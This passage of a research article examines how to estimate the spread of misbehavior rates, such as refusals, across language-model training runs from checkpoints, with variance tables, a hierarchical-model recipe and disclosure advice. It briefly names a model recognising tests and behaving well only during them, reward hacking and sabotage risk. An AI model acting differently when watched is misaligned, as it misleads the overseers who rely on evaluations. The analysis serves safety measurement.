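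After supervised fine-tuning, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of the requests and the safety-text branch 88.2%. The preference training rewarded helpfulness and, as a side effect, reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text branch and 24.0 in the safety-text branch. The 8.2-point difference was large compared with its standard deviation across seeds, 0.9 points.

The same pattern appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. The web-text branch lost 16.9 points and the safety-text branch lost 6.1. The pattern also appeared in a Pythia model of similar size, with losses of 25.3 and 10.5 points. The order of the data mattered too. Of two branches trained on both filtered web text and safety text, the one trained on safety text last lost about 21 points, and the one trained on it first lost about 36.

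Comparing the web-text and safety-text branches after supervised fine-tuning would have shown almost no difference in refusal. Studies of a deployed assistant that use branches or late checkpoints should therefore put each one through all of post-training, not just the first stage.

The effect faded when the branches separated later. Lu and colleagues always used 500 million tokens, so the last stretch made up a smaller share of training each time:

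| Tokens before the branches separated | Last stretch as a share of earlier training | Difference in refusal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The 9.1-point figure in the top row includes test prompts that overlapped with the safety text, which the 8.2-point figure leaves out. The difference in the middle row is very uncertain because it had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across only three seeds. The true effect there could be zero or as large as the effect at 49 billion tokens.

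The share of training in the last stretch seems to matter more than the age of the checkpoint. When Lu and colleagues returned to the 49-billion-token checkpoint and shortened that stretch to 5 million tokens, the effect nearly vanished there as well. This is mildly reassuring for ordinary late checkpoints of a long run, which differ by a small share of training on the same mix of data.

The six branches differ in data, not in seed, so the gap between them measures the effect of changing the recipe, not weight-level variance within a recipe. Within a recipe, the three seeds changed only the post-training and the evaluation. To measure the effect of randomness in the last part of pretraining, researchers would need branches that train on the same data in different orders.

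### How little a few runs establish

Full reruns reveal all the weight-level variance, but a few of them give only a rough estimate of it. Suppose true misbehavior rates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across independent runs, and tests measure each rate exactly. If s is the observed standard deviation across n runs, the 95% interval for the true one runs from

s × √((n − 1) / h) to s × √((n − 1) / l),

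where l and h are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, l is 0.0506 and h is 7.38, so the interval runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times s. The next table adds the cost of training 7-billion-parameter models as Madaan and colleagues did.

| Runs | Lower end | Upper end | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 × s | 32 × s | 31,000 |
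| 3 | 0.52 × s | 6.3 × s | 46,000 |
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.9 × s | 76,000 |
| 10 | 0.69 × s | 1.8 × s | 153,000 |
| 20 | 0.76 × s | 1.5 × s | 306,000 |
| 50 | 0.84 × s | 1.25 × s | 764,000 |

A third run helps a lot, because it cuts the upper end of the interval from 32 to 6.3 times the observed value. Going from 20 runs to 50 takes ten times as many extra runs as going from two to five, and lowers the upper end much less.

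*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a study of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining, shows how this uncertainty affects a comparison with checkpoints. Its experiments with 3-billion-parameter models used about 1.07 trillion tokens, so repeating every configuration was too expensive. Three seeds of the baseline had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. The paper gives a checkpoint standard deviation of 0.5 points for the configuration. Separate runs therefore look half as variable as checkpoints, but the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.13 to 1.6 points, or from about a quarter of the checkpoint figure to about three times it.

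The normality assumption matters most when bad runs are rare. In the lottery world, three runs are all clean 97% of the time. Their observed standard deviation is then zero, and the formula gives an interval from zero to zero, although the true standard deviation is about 10 percentage points.

### Borrowing a ratio from many small runs

Combining many small groups of runs gives a more precise estimate of the standard deviation. For example, if the true standard deviation were the same for all 25 DataDecide recipes, the 75 complete runs would give 50 degrees of freedom, and the interval would narrow to between 0.84 and 1.24 times the observed value.

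A hierarchical model allows recipes to differ and estimates by how much. It extends the calibration ratio from one public suite to many recipes. An analyst could build one as follows:

1. Post-train and test late checkpoints from several small runs of each recipe.
2. Convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For each recipe j, split the results into a trend, a run effect and a fluctuation, as before, and estimate Aⱼ, Uⱼ and cⱼ.
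3. Compute the ratio of weight-level variance to late-checkpoint variance, Rⱼ = (Aⱼ + Uⱼ) / (Uⱼ(1 − cⱼ)). This is the square of the calibration ratio.
4. Treat the values of ln Rⱼ as draws from a normal distribution, and estimate its mean and standard deviation.
5. Measure the late-checkpoint variance of the one large run, and multiply it by values of R drawn from that distribution.

The analyst would fit all the small runs together, so that recipes with noisy data count for less. Using log-odds helps when the models have very different average rates. A small change in log-odds changes the rate p by about p(1 − p) times as much. The standard deviation of 3.44 percentage points that Chang and colleagues found around an average of 53% corresponds to about 0.14 in log-odds. Around an average of 1%, the same spread in log-odds would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage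 points.

Suppose the small runs give a typical calibration ratio of 2, and recipes typically differ from it by a factor of 1.5. If the large run has a late-checkpoint standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% range for the standard deviation across finished models is about 0.9 to 4.4 points. More small runs can't narrow this range, because it reflects real differences between recipes. The late-checkpoint standard deviation is also uncertain, and if the checkpoints carry as much information about it as six independent ones, the range widens to about 0.7 to 5.5 points.

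Such a range is wide but still useful, since it could rule out a spread of 10 points. It depends on several assumptions, each of which could fail:

- The large run's ratio comes from the same distribution as the small runs' ratios. The ratio could change with size, since only the larger models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied grew more alike across seeds late in training. An analyst can add size as a predictor, but would still have to extrapolate far beyond the small runs.
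- Run effects follow a normal distribution. The split outcomes that Zhao and colleagues found would violate this, and so would an occasional failed run. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used three PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters, and one of them developed very differently from the others. Van der Wal and colleagues had found two such exceptions among the ten runs of that size. Three runs picked at random from those ten would include neither exception 47% of the time.
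- The late checkpoints are comparable. If the large run lowers its learning rate on a different schedule or saves checkpoints at different intervals, its fluctuations will differ for reasons unrelated to the spread across runs.
- The analyst has separated the trend from the fluctuations. In the one large run, a slow fluctuation can look exactly like a trend.
- The ratio carries over between behaviors and forms of post-training. A ratio for refusals may be wrong for deception, and the results from Lu and colleagues show that one more stage of post-training can expose differences that were previously hidden.
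- Tests work equally well on small and large models. If only the large model recognizes tests and behaves well during them, its late checkpoints will look stable whatever they would do in deployment.

Nobody appears to have fitted such a model to a safety behavior, but the 150 models from Chang and colleagues would be a good start. Adding four earlier checkpoints from late in each of the 75 pretraining runs would take at least 300 more post-training passes on 1-billion-parameter models.

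### What developers do with snapshots

At least one large developer already tests several snapshots of a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of several snapshots with broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without safeguards or other harmlessness training, and the final release candidate. Anthropic's stated purpose was to understand how capabilities related to catastrophic risk changed during training.

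That is a sound use of checkpoints, because it concerns the development of one model. The helpful-only snapshots instead show what the model can do without its safeguards. Their training differs by design, so a developer could not average them with the safety-trained snapshots to estimate how often the training recipe produces a dangerous model.

Anthropic also draws on a different reference class, its earlier models, when forming expectations about misalignment. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists experience with earlier models among its prior expectations about sabotage, alongside training incentives and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the later model Claude Mythos Preview, again lists this experience as background and treats the monitoring of training as a separate category of evidence. The system card for the same model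 also covers monitoring of behavior during training, as part of its review of reward hacking.

Earlier models have an advantage over checkpoints because models from separate pretraining runs don't share a run effect. They are also finished models and have a record of real use. But each came from a different recipe, and a new model is usually more capable than all of them. Ten well-behaved predecessors would put a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance of a bad run only if the new model were exchangeable with them. That assumption fails if newer models are better at recognizing tests.

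### What to disclose

A developer who publishes results from checkpoints should make clear how many independent runs support each number. Readers also need enough detail to judge which kind of variation the results measure. The developer should state:

- the number of runs and the number of checkpoints, as separate figures, including any runs that failed or that the developer restarted;
- the step of every checkpoint, the reason for choosing it, and the learning-rate schedule over that stretch;
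- the post-training that each checkpoint received, with the number of seeds, and the data that each model trained on last, which Lu and colleagues also recommend reporting;
- the number of episodes per checkpoint, whether every checkpoint faced the same prompts, and how the analysis removed sampling noise;
- the misbehavior rate at each checkpoint, before any averaging or removal of trends;
- for branches, the point where they separated, what changed afterward, and whether they kept the optimizer's memory;
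- for any estimate of the spread across runs, the source of the ratio, the size of the models behind it, and a 95% interval.

If there was only one run, the developer should say that the spread across runs is unmeasured rather than leave readers to infer it from the checkpoints.
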